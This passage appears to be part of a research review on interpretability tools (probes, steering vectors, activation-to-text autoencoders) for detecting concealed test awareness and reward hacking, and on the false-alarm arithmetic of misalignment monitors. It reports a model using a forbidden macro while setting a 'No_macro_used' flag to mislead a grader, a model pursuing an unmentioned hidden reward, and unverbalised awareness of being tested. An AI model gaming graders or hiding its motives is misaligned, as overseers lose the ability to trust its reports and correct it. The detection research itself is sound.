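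By this measure, the rate of awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten Claude never mentioned a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports rates of 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems. The rate was below 1% for real conversations on claude.ai. It was 4% for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but that was only two of 50 transcripts, and both were false alarms caused by the user and Claude discussing evaluations they were designing.

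Nobody can directly observe whether Claude believes it is being tested, so the researchers checked whether their measure changed when that belief should change. One check compared evaluations with real use. Another added a steering vector computed from a prompt that announced a test and a matched control. On all six evaluations they tried, steering towards test awareness raised the measure and steering away lowered it. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic. For instance, a chemistry question with four options became a message from someone who had just run the analysis in a lab. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same in every case, although some of the differences were within noise.

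The steering result is the most informative about the tool because the prompt text stays the same. It shows that the descriptions respond to a direction associated with announced tests. The other two checks change format along with realism, so they can't separate a belief about being tested from mere recognition of a benchmark. Some of the positive descriptions are ambiguous in the same way. One mentioned "MMLU-style question conventions", after a well-known multiple-choice benchmark, and another found a task consistent with the SWE-bench format.

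The percentages also depend on how many tokens the researchers sample. If each description independently has a chance $q$ of counting as aware, the chance of flagging a transcript from $n$ tokens is

$$P = 1-(1-q)^n$$

With $n=50$, the 26% for SWE-bench corresponds to a $q$ of only 0.6%. Sampling 200 tokens instead would raise the 26% to 70% if awareness were spread evenly across transcripts, but it probably clusters in some of them, so the increase would be smaller. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that the 50-token rule is arbitrary and recommend using the measure only for comparisons.

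It can also miss awareness that Claude states explicitly. On the blackmail test, Claude mentioned the possibility of a test more often than the descriptions did. This is partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response, but even descriptions of tokens right next to an explicit mention didn't show awareness.

The same tool has found apparent reward hacking. During training, Claude Mythos Preview received a task that prohibited macros (small pieces of reusable code). It used one anyway and added a variable named "No_macro_used", set to true. The tool's descriptions referred to misleading a grader, which the model's written output never mentioned.

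A simpler experiment adds causal evidence. A user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while the system prompt indicated a reward for even ones. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took the description of an activation at the end of the reward rule, changed "reward" to "penalty", converted both versions back into activations and steered Claude with the difference between them. Claude then gave odd numbers more often than when steered with a random vector. The behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reliably reproduce the setup through Anthropic's public interface.

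### What the labels measure

People can debate whether a comment is toxic by reading it, but reading a model's code may not show whether the model was reward hacking. Two people could agree on what every line does and still disagree about whether the model meant to solve the task. A probe can't resolve that disagreement, because training it requires examples in which someone has already judged the model's intent.

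One response is to label the model's assessment of its solution instead of its conduct. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* divides the concept into three parts: whether the model assesses a solution as correct, what score it predicts, and whether it reasons about an exploit. In principle, the first two would distinguish the sorting examples. A model that overlooked the duplicates and a model that stored the answers should both predict that their function will pass, but only the first should assess its function as correct.

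The labels come from the model's answers to questions about a set of tasks and solutions that stays the same throughout training. The researchers read the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model answers, so that the probe can't simply detect whichever hack the model wrote. But as with the probes for conflicting instructions, the activation may mainly reflect the answer the model is about to give. That answer is a good label only if it is accurate.

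Another option is to train a model so that its awareness of being tested visibly changes its behavior. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to add type hints (notes on what kind of data a variable holds) to Python code more often in test-like settings. They then resampled the models' written reasoning to remove every detected mention of a test. The gap in type-hint use between test-like and other settings was still 7.0% in a Nemotron model and 65.3% in a smaller Qwen3.5 model.

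A label based only on what the model mentions would therefore miss many cases where the setting still changes its behaviour. The type hints are also an imperfect label, because a model could learn to add them in response to certain cues without representing the situation as a test.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) shows how poorly existing probes can do against labels of this kind. A model organism is a model that researchers train to have a behaviour they want to study. The paper tests how well ten probes predict whether its model organism will produce a particular marker, using activations from just before the model begins to reason. The best probe had a median AUROC of 0.661 across four benchmarks, and its results on two of them were compatible with guessing.

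Four directions derived from contrasting prompts did worse, with medians of 0.45 to 0.56. All four scored below 0.5 on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. One of them reached 0.931 on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, so it would have looked like an excellent detector if tested only on BBH. The probes may have failed because this model's trained awareness differs from ordinary test awareness. If so, "test awareness" covers at least two things, and a probe for one is little help in detecting the other.

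### Why rare events cause so many false alarms

Even with perfect labels, a monitor for rare behaviour mostly raises false alarms unless its false-alarm rate is extremely low. Let $d$ be the share of real cases it catches, $f$ the share of harmless cases it flags, and $\pi$ the share of all cases that are real. The share of alarms that are genuine is

$$\frac{d\,\pi}{d\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}$$

For realistic rates, we can use a misuse monitor at Anthropic. It doesn't read activations, but asks Claude to assess the safety of each conversation right after responding. As Zhang, Xia and colleagues report in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (2026), it flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considers potentially harmful, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Suppose a reward-hacking probe had the same rates and monitored a million conversations:

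| Share with reward hacking | Hacks caught | False alarms | Genuine alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 390,000 | 5,000 | 98.7 |
| 1 in 100 | 7,800 | 9,900 | 44.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 780 | 9,990 | 7.2 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 78 | 9,999 | 0.8 |

The probe is equally good in every row, so its AUROC could be the same throughout. On Goodfire's benchmarks, where at least half of the rollouts contained hacking, nearly every alarm would be genuine. At one hack per thousand conversations, about 13 of every 14 alarms would be false. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* set its training monitor's threshold at a 5% false-positive rate, which at this frequency of hacking would produce nearly 50,000 false alarms per million conversations.

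At a base rate of one in a thousand, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.08% for half of the alarms to be genuine. A researcher would need about 3,800 harmless conversations with no false alarms to be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than that. Many test sets in this literature contain a few hundred examples.

### Monitors in production

Developers can reduce the false alarms by following a low-compute monitor with a more careful one. Probes suit the first stage because the model computes its activations anyway. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes such a system for internal use. It starts with activation probes, followed by a model that reviews cases, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response.

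In the one-in-a-thousand example, the second stage would have to review 10,770 conversations instead of a million. If it confirmed 90% of the real hacks and 2% of the false alarms, 702 hacks and about 200 false alarms would remain, so 78% of the remaining alarms would be real. These reviewer rates are invented, and they may be optimistic for hacks that leave no trace in the text. A reviewer that sees only the transcript could dismiss those hacks, even though catching them is the main reason to use a probe.

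Natural language autoencoders take too much compute to use as a first stage. They generate about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 1,000-token reply would take about half a million tokens. They are more practical for investigating particular cases. Anthropic reports that, in one exercise, an automated auditor found the hidden motivation of a deliberately misaligned Claude model 12–15% of the time with the tool and less than 3% of the time without it.

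Monitoring activations has become more urgent as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic now bases some of its production monitors on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

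## Rankings across many concepts and what explains them

A fair ranking tests every concept with the same procedure, because scores from different papers also reflect differences in models, texts and methods. For example, a toxicity probe that scores 0.98 in one paper and a deception probe that scores 0.69 in another don't show that toxicity is easier to isolate. A handful of studies have used the same procedure for every concept, with up to 36 concepts each. They mostly rank concepts by how deep in the model each one stands out or by how well steering works, and these rankings may not match how well a probe detects each concept.

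Even a shared procedure may not make results comparable if the tasks differ. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) first compared five families of prompts, such as arithmetic and geography, which had different formats and different numbers of possible answers. A measure meant to predict how well each family could be steered correlated at only 0.18 with how well steering worked. Billa then built families that all had two possible answers, about 22 prompts per answer and consistent templates. Across 24 of these, the correlation was 0.86 to 0.91, depending on the model. Differences between the tasks had apparently hidden the relationship in the first comparison, and tasks differ much more between papers than within this one.

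### How deep in the model a concept stands out

Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, studied seven concepts in 35 models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. The concepts were credibility, certainty, causation, temporal order, sentiment, negation and moral valence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 250 contrasting pairs of texts for each one. At every layer, Henry measured how far apart the two groups were at the last token:

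$$S = \frac{\|\mu^{+}-\mu^{-}\|}{\sqrt{\tfrac12\big(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma^{+}+\operatorname{tr}\Sigma^{-}\big)}}$$

The numerator is the distance between the two groups' means. The denominator is roughly the distance from a typical example to its own group's mean, so $S$ is 1 when the two distances are roughly equal. Because the denominator includes variation in every direction, $S$ can be low at a layer where a probe works well by ignoring irrelevant variation.

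Henry plotted $S$ against depth and divided each model into stretches of layers around the peaks. He calls these stretches concept allocation zones. On average, a concept had 2.2 zones per model. In GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers, negation's main peak came first, at 27% of the depth. Temporal order, certainty, moral valence, sentiment and causation followed between layers 21 and 25, and credibility came last, at 94%.

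The first version of the paper, from May 2026, reported that models broadly agree on such an order. Henry measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of concept pairs that a model puts in the same order as the average model minus the share it puts in the opposite order. $\tau$ was positive in all 26 models tested, with a median of 0.473. In August, Henry published a second version with a new calculation on 29 models, and the median dropped to 0.05. At that value, a model puts about 53% of pairs in the same order as the average model, where chance would give 50%. Henry couldn't fully reconstruct how the first figure came about.

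The new result depends on which peak represents a concept that has several. Henry's main analysis uses the zone with the highest overall score, and that score also rewards width. Using the tallest peak instead raises the median $\tau$ to 0.43. To his credit, Henry reports the less favourable figure as the main one, but an order that appears or disappears depending on this choice is not very solid. In GPT-2-XL, for example, negation has zones at 27% and 40% of the depth with almost the same score, so a small change in the data could switch which zone is used and move negation past another concept in the order.

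A larger study by Henry covers 17 concepts in 28 models. The median $\tau$ was 0.404, and $\tau$ was positive in 27 models and zero in the other. The shallowest concept was specificity, at an average depth of 21.4%, and the deepest was exfiltration (smuggling data out of a system), at 81.0%. Henry (2026), in *Causally Active, Not Decorative*, summarises the pattern as syntactic concepts at 21–37% of the depth and behavioural ones at 68–81%, and calls it "a moderate-strength tendency, not a clean law". That seems right, although specificity is a strange example of a syntactic concept.

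A $\tau$ of 0.404 means that about 70% of pairs are in the usual order and 30% are reversed. A division into two broad groups could produce a value this high on its own. If seven concepts always came before the other ten, and the order within each group was random, 70 of the 136 pairs would always be in the same order. The rest would cancel out on average, giving a $\tau$ of 70/136, or 0.51. The observed value is therefore not evidence of a finer ranking.

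The results also depend on the choice of texts. On four models, Henry replaced Claude's pairs with pairs written by 14 different models. The broad categories stayed in the same order, but individual peaks moved by a median of 9.4 percentage points. The 17 concepts span about 60 points, so neighbours in the ranking are less than 4 points apart on average and could easily swap places.

Some of the pairs also have the wrong contrast. When 31 people checked the newer pairs, 14 of the 17 concepts had pass rates of at least 76%, but none of the ten moral valence pairs they rated passed. The negative texts expressed the opposite moral judgement instead of none. The depth reported for "moral valence" is therefore the depth measured for the contrast between good and bad. Probe accuracy would not reveal this mistake, because a probe can separate opposites perfectly.

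A concept also doesn't necessarily stand out at the depth where the model uses it. Henry removed concept directions at single layers, and in 304 of 442 cases this reduced the final separation more just after a zone than at its peak. But that test is partly circular, because the removal deletes the same difference in means that $S$ measures. In a pilot experiment that measured the effect on next-word predictions instead, removing the direction at the peak had no more effect than removing it at a matched control layer.

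Palit and colleagues compared four concepts using a different definition of depth: the layer where the average probe score of the positive examples rises most from the previous layer. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, this was layer 14 for truthfulness and layer 22 for toxicity. The sentiment score also rose late. For reasoning, they contrasted questions that combine several facts with questions about a single fact. The reasoning score fell below its starting value between layers 6 and 14 and recovered at layer 15. But the two kinds of question came from different datasets, so this probe may partly have picked up differences between the datasets.

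In Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, toxicity rose most steeply at layer 14 and truthfulness at layer 1. In both models, therefore, truthfulness had its steepest rise at an earlier layer than toxicity, although toxicity has much stronger word cues. Palit and colleagues had described sentiment as an early-layer signal when they introduced their concepts.

Palit and colleagues' order and Henry's order can differ and both be correct, because one is based on growth in a raw score and the other on distance relative to spread. The raw score can jump most at a layer well after the first one where a probe works. Activations tend to get longer as blocks add to the residual stream, which leaves more room for large jumps in late layers. A toxicity probe could therefore be accurate at layer 3 even if the raw score rises most steeply at layer 22.

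### Separation and steering for 36 behaviours

Steering gives a more practical ranking, since it tests whether a direction can change what the model does. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steered Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 behaviours, each with 1,000 multiple-choice questions. One question tests for short-sightedness by having the model choose between 10 dollars now and 100 dollars after a week. Another set of questions tests whether the model is willing to manipulate people to reach its goals.

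For each behaviour, Braun completed 250 questions with both answers and calculated the difference in mean activations between the two answers at layer 13. He then added this vector while the model answered 500 other questions. Steering pushed the model in the wrong direction on 3% of questions for the most reliable behaviour and on 50%, which is no better than chance, for the least reliable.

Behaviours were easier to steer if their positive and negative examples were well separated along the steering vector. Braun measured this with the discriminability index $d'$. After projecting the activations onto the vector, each group has a mean $m$ and a variance $s^2$, and

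$$d' = \frac{|m^{+}-m^{-}|}{\sqrt{\tfrac12\,(s_{+}^2+s_{-}^2)}}$$

In the first section's example, the three toxic comments scored 2.1, 1.4 and −0.3, and the three harmless ones scored 0.8, −0.9 and −1.6. The means are 1.07 and −0.57, and both variances are 1.02, so $d'$ is 1.63 divided by 1.01, or 1.62. If the scores followed bell curves with equal variances, this would correspond to an AUROC of 0.87, close to the actual 0.89. Unlike AUROC, $d'$ keeps growing as the gap between the groups widens, even after they no longer overlap. It also differs from Henry's $S$ in that it only counts variation along one line.

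The second predictor was how well the individual questions agree on a direction. Each question has its own difference in activations between its two answers, and Braun calculated the average cosine between these differences and the steering vector. In his other results, a typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector for the most steerable behaviours and more than four times as long for the least steerable. The steering vector is shorter because it is the average of the differences, and those that point in conflicting directions partly cancel. If all the differences had the same length, the average cosine would be the steering vector's length divided by that length, which is about 0.5 for the most steerable behaviours and less than 0.25 for the least.

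Another of Braun's experiments suggests that agreement between questions isn't what makes steering work. He tried seven ways of building the training prompts, some of which began with an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour. The instructions made the questions agree much more closely, but steering didn't become more reliable. This is probably because the same instruction adds the same difference to every question, as in Noël's test framings, and agreement is informative only when it comes from the concept rather than the wording.

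The ranking of behaviours doesn't seem to be specific to one prompt format. The seven kinds of prompt produced quite different vectors, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, but a behaviour that was hard to steer with one was usually hard to steer with the others. Braun also cites earlier work by Tan and colleagues in which the ranking was similar in Llama-2-7B-Chat and a Qwen model.

Braun notes that classifiers fitted to the activations could separate even the less steerable behaviours without overlap, which would suggest that a concept can be easy to read but hard to steer. But he fitted the classifiers to 1,000 activations with 4,096 numbers each and projected those same activations, so the clean separation could be due to overfitting.

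### Directions that change with the question

Braun steered every behaviour at the same layer, so some may have ranked low only because their best layer was elsewhere. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, make this criticism of steering studies in general, including AxBench, a benchmark of many concepts on which fixed vectors worked very inconsistently. They searched for a good layer and strength separately for each concept, with up to 50 attempts per search. The best layers were far apart, such as layer 5 for a professional tone and layer 44 for hedging in Llama-3.3-70B.

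Their 20 concepts are ways of answering. Some are tones or attitudes, such as professional or evil, and others are obsessions, such as mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge in reply to everything. A language model judged each steered reply on how strongly it showed the concept and how coherent it was, both from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged the two. These are the best results for eight of the concepts:

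| Concept | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional | 92.9 | 92.9 | 93.5 |
| Hedging | 89.1 | 91.3 | 90.3 |
| Moralizing | 86.1 | 91.0 | 86.0 |
| Sycophantic | 64.0 | 84.8 | 67.6 |
| Golden Gate Bridge | 61.4 | 81.9 | 66.1 |
| Apathetic | 68.7 | 74.2 | 69.9 |
| Self-deprecating | 57.2 | 76.2 | 62.6 |
| Evil | 55.3 | 79.8 | 59.9 |

The professional tone came first in all three models. Evil came last in two of them, and apathy came last in Gemma-3-27B.

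A concept's place at either end of the ranking is weak evidence of how well the models represent it. Chat models already write in a fairly professional tone, so weak steering in an early layer may be enough to produce it. Expressing some of the concepts at the bottom inherently lowers the coherence score. When the researchers told Gemma-3-27B to be apathetic, its replies scored 46 for coherence and 64 overall, compared with 74 overall for steering. The same is true of self-deprecation but not of evil, for which instructions scored 86 and steering 80.

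To explain the differences, Robertson and colleagues asked whether a concept's direction stays the same from question to question. They used five pairs of instructions for each concept, one asking for it and the other not, and 100 questions. This gives 500 differences between activations. Let $\gamma$ be the average cosine between two differences that come from the same question but different instructions, and $A$ the average cosine over all pairs of differences. Their measure, which they call granularity, is

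$$G = \frac{\gamma}{A}$$

If different instructions give directions with a cosine of 0.6 on the same question, but the average over all pairs is only 0.5, $G$ is 1.2. The direction then changes with the question, so a single vector can only approximate it. In Gemma-3-27B, $G$ ranged from 0.73 for hallucinating to 1.18 for constantly mentioning books and other media.

Values of $G$ below 1 are odd for a measure of rotation, because they mean that differences agree less within a question than overall. They occur because two differences from the same question always have different instructions, while a fifth of the pairs from different questions have the same instructions. $G$ therefore falls when the wording of the instructions matters a lot, even if the direction rotates just as much. Hallucinating is an example, because two of its five instruction pairs gave directions that didn't match the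 others.

Across the 60 combinations of model and concept, granularity had a correlation of −0.46 with the best steering result. The relationship also holds within each model, with rank correlations, calculated from the published tables, of −0.38 for Gemma-3-27B, −0.45 for Llama-3.3-70B and −0.51 for Gemma-2-2B. It therefore isn't just a result of mixing the models, even though Gemma-3-27B had both the lowest granularity and the best results on average. Granularity is a real but modest predictor, accounting for about a fifth of the variation in the best steering result.

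Robertson and colleagues also split the variation in direction by source. On average, 42% depended on the question, 16% on the instruction, and 42% on the combination of the two. The ranking of concepts by how much they depended on the question was similar in all three models, with humour and sycophancy near the top and hallucinating and moralizing near the bottom.

The paper describes high-granularity concepts as specific and hard to steer, and low-granularity concepts as abstract and easier to steer. The most specific and most abstract examples fit this description. A professional tone is much the same in a reply about taxes and a reply about cooking, but working the Golden Gate Bridge into each takes a different idea. There are many exceptions, though. Cryptography is about as specific a topic as the bridge, but it steered well in every model (83 to 90), while evil is abstract and steered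 badly.

### Steering towards a single word

Billa found the strongest predictor, but for the narrowest kind of concept. Each of the 24 families has two possible answers, both single tokens. Billa applied the logit lens at every layer and measured how often the top word was already the right answer:

$$A_{\text{lin}} = \text{share of prompts whose top-scoring token in } W_U\,\text{norm}(h) \text{ is correct}$$

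As before, $W_U$ turns the activation $h$ into token scores. This measures output alignment, or whether the model represents the answer in the form it will use to output it. Billa then steered the model towards one of the two answers with a difference-in-means vector and recorded how much that answer's probability rose.

Continents were among the easiest concepts to isolate. Their output alignment peaked at about 0.7, and steering raised the probability of the chosen answer by 0.77 in Llama-3.1-8B. Parity, or whether a number is odd or even, was among the hardest, with a rise of 0.003. Billa gives parity's peak alignment as 0.02 in one place and 0.27 in another, but in either case the steering vector promoted the wrong words, and "odd" ranked 13,440th among the tokens it promoted.

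The mechanism is easy to follow. If we ignore the normalisation and the layers in between, adding a vector $d$ to an activation adds the scores of $d$ to the scores of every word:

$$W_U(h+d) = W_U h + W_U d$$

Steering with $d$ makes "Europe" more likely if $d$ gives "Europe" a high score. If $d$ gives high scores to unrelated words, steering with it doesn't help, no matter how well $d$ separates the examples.

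Gender is an exception. Its alignment was 0.50 and its vector pointed at "she", but the probability of "she" rose by only 0.012. Billa argues that this probability had little room to rise because it was already about 0.4. That isn't convincing, because it could still have more than doubled.

The correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 are also partly due to families where both numbers are close to zero. Excluding families with an alignment below 0.1 reduced the correlation to about 0.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-2.8B, although it stayed at 0.84 or more in three other models. More importantly, the predictor and the result both concern the same output words, so we should expect them to be closely related. The correlation tells us little about concepts, such as deference, that no single word expresses. In a separate demonstration, Billa could steer refusal at the middle layer of a small Llama model, whereas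 steering at the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B had no effect on factual answers.

A logistic regression probe classified the examples with more than 93% accuracy at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, but steering had no effect in the early layers. Probe accuracy therefore can't identify the best layers for steering in this experiment.

### Where the orders agree and clash

None of these studies ranks many concepts by how well a probe detects them on new data. For that, there are only the smaller comparisons from earlier sections, such as the Toronto study of ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. Putting these together with the depth and steering rankings gives a mixed picture:

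| Question | Results that suggest yes | Results that suggest no |
|---|---|---|
| Do models agree on the order? | Robertson and colleagues: a professional tone steers best in all three models. Billa: output alignment in a small Qwen model predicts steering in Llama-3.1-8B (0.85) | Henry: almost no agreement on the depth of seven concepts. Palit and colleagues: truthfulness rises halfway through one model and at the start of another |
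| Do concepts with strong word cues come first? | Toronto study: democracy is the easiest of four to read | Palit and colleagues: toxicity rises later than truthfulness. Robertson and colleagues: the Golden Gate Bridge is hard to steer |
| Are abstract concepts harder? | Manchester study of concreteness: differences between abstract things are the hardest to read | Robertson and colleagues: hedging and moralizing steer better than the Golden Gate Bridge |
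| Do concepts that separate well also steer well? | Braun: separation along the steering vector predicts success | Billa: a probe works at layers where steering does nothing |

The findings in the last row only appear to conflict. Braun measured separation along the vector later used for steering, while Billa's probe could use any direction.

The results in the third row do conflict, but one study tested reading and the other tested steering. The studies also use "abstract" differently. The Manchester study applied it to things, and the steering study applied it to styles of writing. Henry uses it in a third sense. Across 17 concepts and 45 models, the concepts he considered more abstract tended to stand out over a wider range of layers, with a correlation of 0.31. However, he ranked their abstractness himself, although he had originally proposed using published ratings.

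### Testing the explanations

Researchers have suggested many reasons why some concepts are harder to isolate than others. The best test would be to measure each possible cause for the same large set of concepts and see which ones predict difficulty. So far, researchers have tested only output alignment and rotation with context in roughly this way, and both for steering rather than detection.

Word cues clearly raise detection scores on ordinary data, as the text-only baselines for toxicity, jailbreak prompts and ambition showed, but they don't explain the other rankings. Of Lee and Kondor's three main concepts, jailbreak prompts had the strongest word cues but transferred worst to another model. The Golden Gate Bridge did poorly in steering despite its distinctive vocabulary.

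Henry tested a related idea, that a concept's early peaks come from words and its later ones from context. If so, the direction at an early peak should resemble the embeddings of typical words, such as "reliable" and "dubious" for credibility. The cosine similarity was about 0.02 at both early and late peaks, as expected for random vectors. This is evidence against the simplest version of the idea, but early peaks could still depend on words, because at least one block has already transformed the embeddings by then.

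There is little evidence that concepts are hard to isolate because people disagree about them. In the Toronto study, GPT-4o's labels matched human ones better for ambition than for democracy, yet democracy was easier to read from activations, although that comparison covers only four concepts. For steering, Robertson and colleagues had two more language models judge the replies. The average scores differed by up to 19 points, but the judges mostly agreed on which concepts steered best, with rank correlations between 0.68 and 0.93. So the ranking doesn't depend much on the judge, although all three language models may make the same mistakes.

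Labels can also be consistent but wrong, as they were in the moral valence pairs. Such errors make a concept look easier to isolate than it is.

The rankings in this section don't measure how well a concept can be separated from closely related ones. Researchers have measured this for particular pairs, such as agreeing with a true claim and agreeing with a false one, whose directions are nearly identical in early layers. Palit and colleagues removed from each of their four concept directions the part it shared with the previous ones. This makes the directions perpendicular by construction, so the low cosines they report (at most 0.069) are not evidence of a property of the model, although they interpret them that way. A ranking by specificity would have to test each concept against the ones most similar to it, for example sadness against envy, and would probably look quite different from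 a ranking by AUROC.

The evidence for rotation with context is the most direct. Rotation predicts steering results within each of three models, and Braun's measure of agreement between questions gives a consistent result for 36 other behaviours. However, rotation leaves about four fifths of the variation unexplained, and both studies are correlational. Rotation might also explain why deception probes transfer poorly, since the wording of the instructions accounts for most of the variation in their performance, but nobody has calculated $G$ for the different kinds of lie.

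A concept may also take up several dimensions instead of one. This overlaps with rotation. Suppose a concept has $k$ directions, all of the same length and at right angles, and each question uses one of them equally often. The difference in means then has a cosine of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}$$

with each direction, which is 0.71 for two directions, 0.5 for four and 0.25 for sixteen. In these terms, the most steerable of Braun's behaviours act as if they had about four directions and the least steerable as if they had more than sixteen. Real activations also contain noise, which lowers the cosine in the same way, so these numbers are upper limits rather than estimates.

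Henry provides some evidence that concepts can span several dimensions. When a concept had both an early and a late peak, the average cosine between the two directions was only 0.12 to 0.41, depending on the concept. The model may have two separate representations of a concept such as credibility, or one that gradually rotates from layer to layer, and Henry's data can't distinguish these possibilities. The distinction doesn't matter for a probe at a single layer, so it is more relevant to choosing a layer than to ranking concepts.

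To look for structure that a single direction misses, Billa trained a small nonlinear network to correct an activation before the final step. For geography questions in Gemma-2-2B, this raised accuracy from 28% to 100%. Billa interprets the gap as nonlinear encoding. However, this compares a trained network with an untrained readout, and a trained linear probe also did well at every layer. Much of the gap could therefore come from linear directions that don't yet match the output words.

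The last explanation is that some concepts depend on what the model is going to do. Henry's finding that behavioural concepts are deepest seems to support this, but his models only read texts about behaviour and didn't have to act. Robertson and colleagues come closer to testing it, because they compared activations just before a reply with activations during it. When they searched for a steering vector only in the 15 layers where the concept's direction was most consistent before the reply, the average number of attempts needed to get within 5% of the best result fell from 13.7 to 8.2.

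In 21 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, though, the correlation between the two stages' profiles across layers was below 0.2. The clearest case was the Golden Gate Bridge in Gemma-2-2B. Before the reply, its direction was most consistent in early layers, but steering worked best in layers 24 and 25, and limiting the search lowered the score by 9 points. A probe trained on finished replies could fail in the same way if someone used it to predict what the model was about to say.
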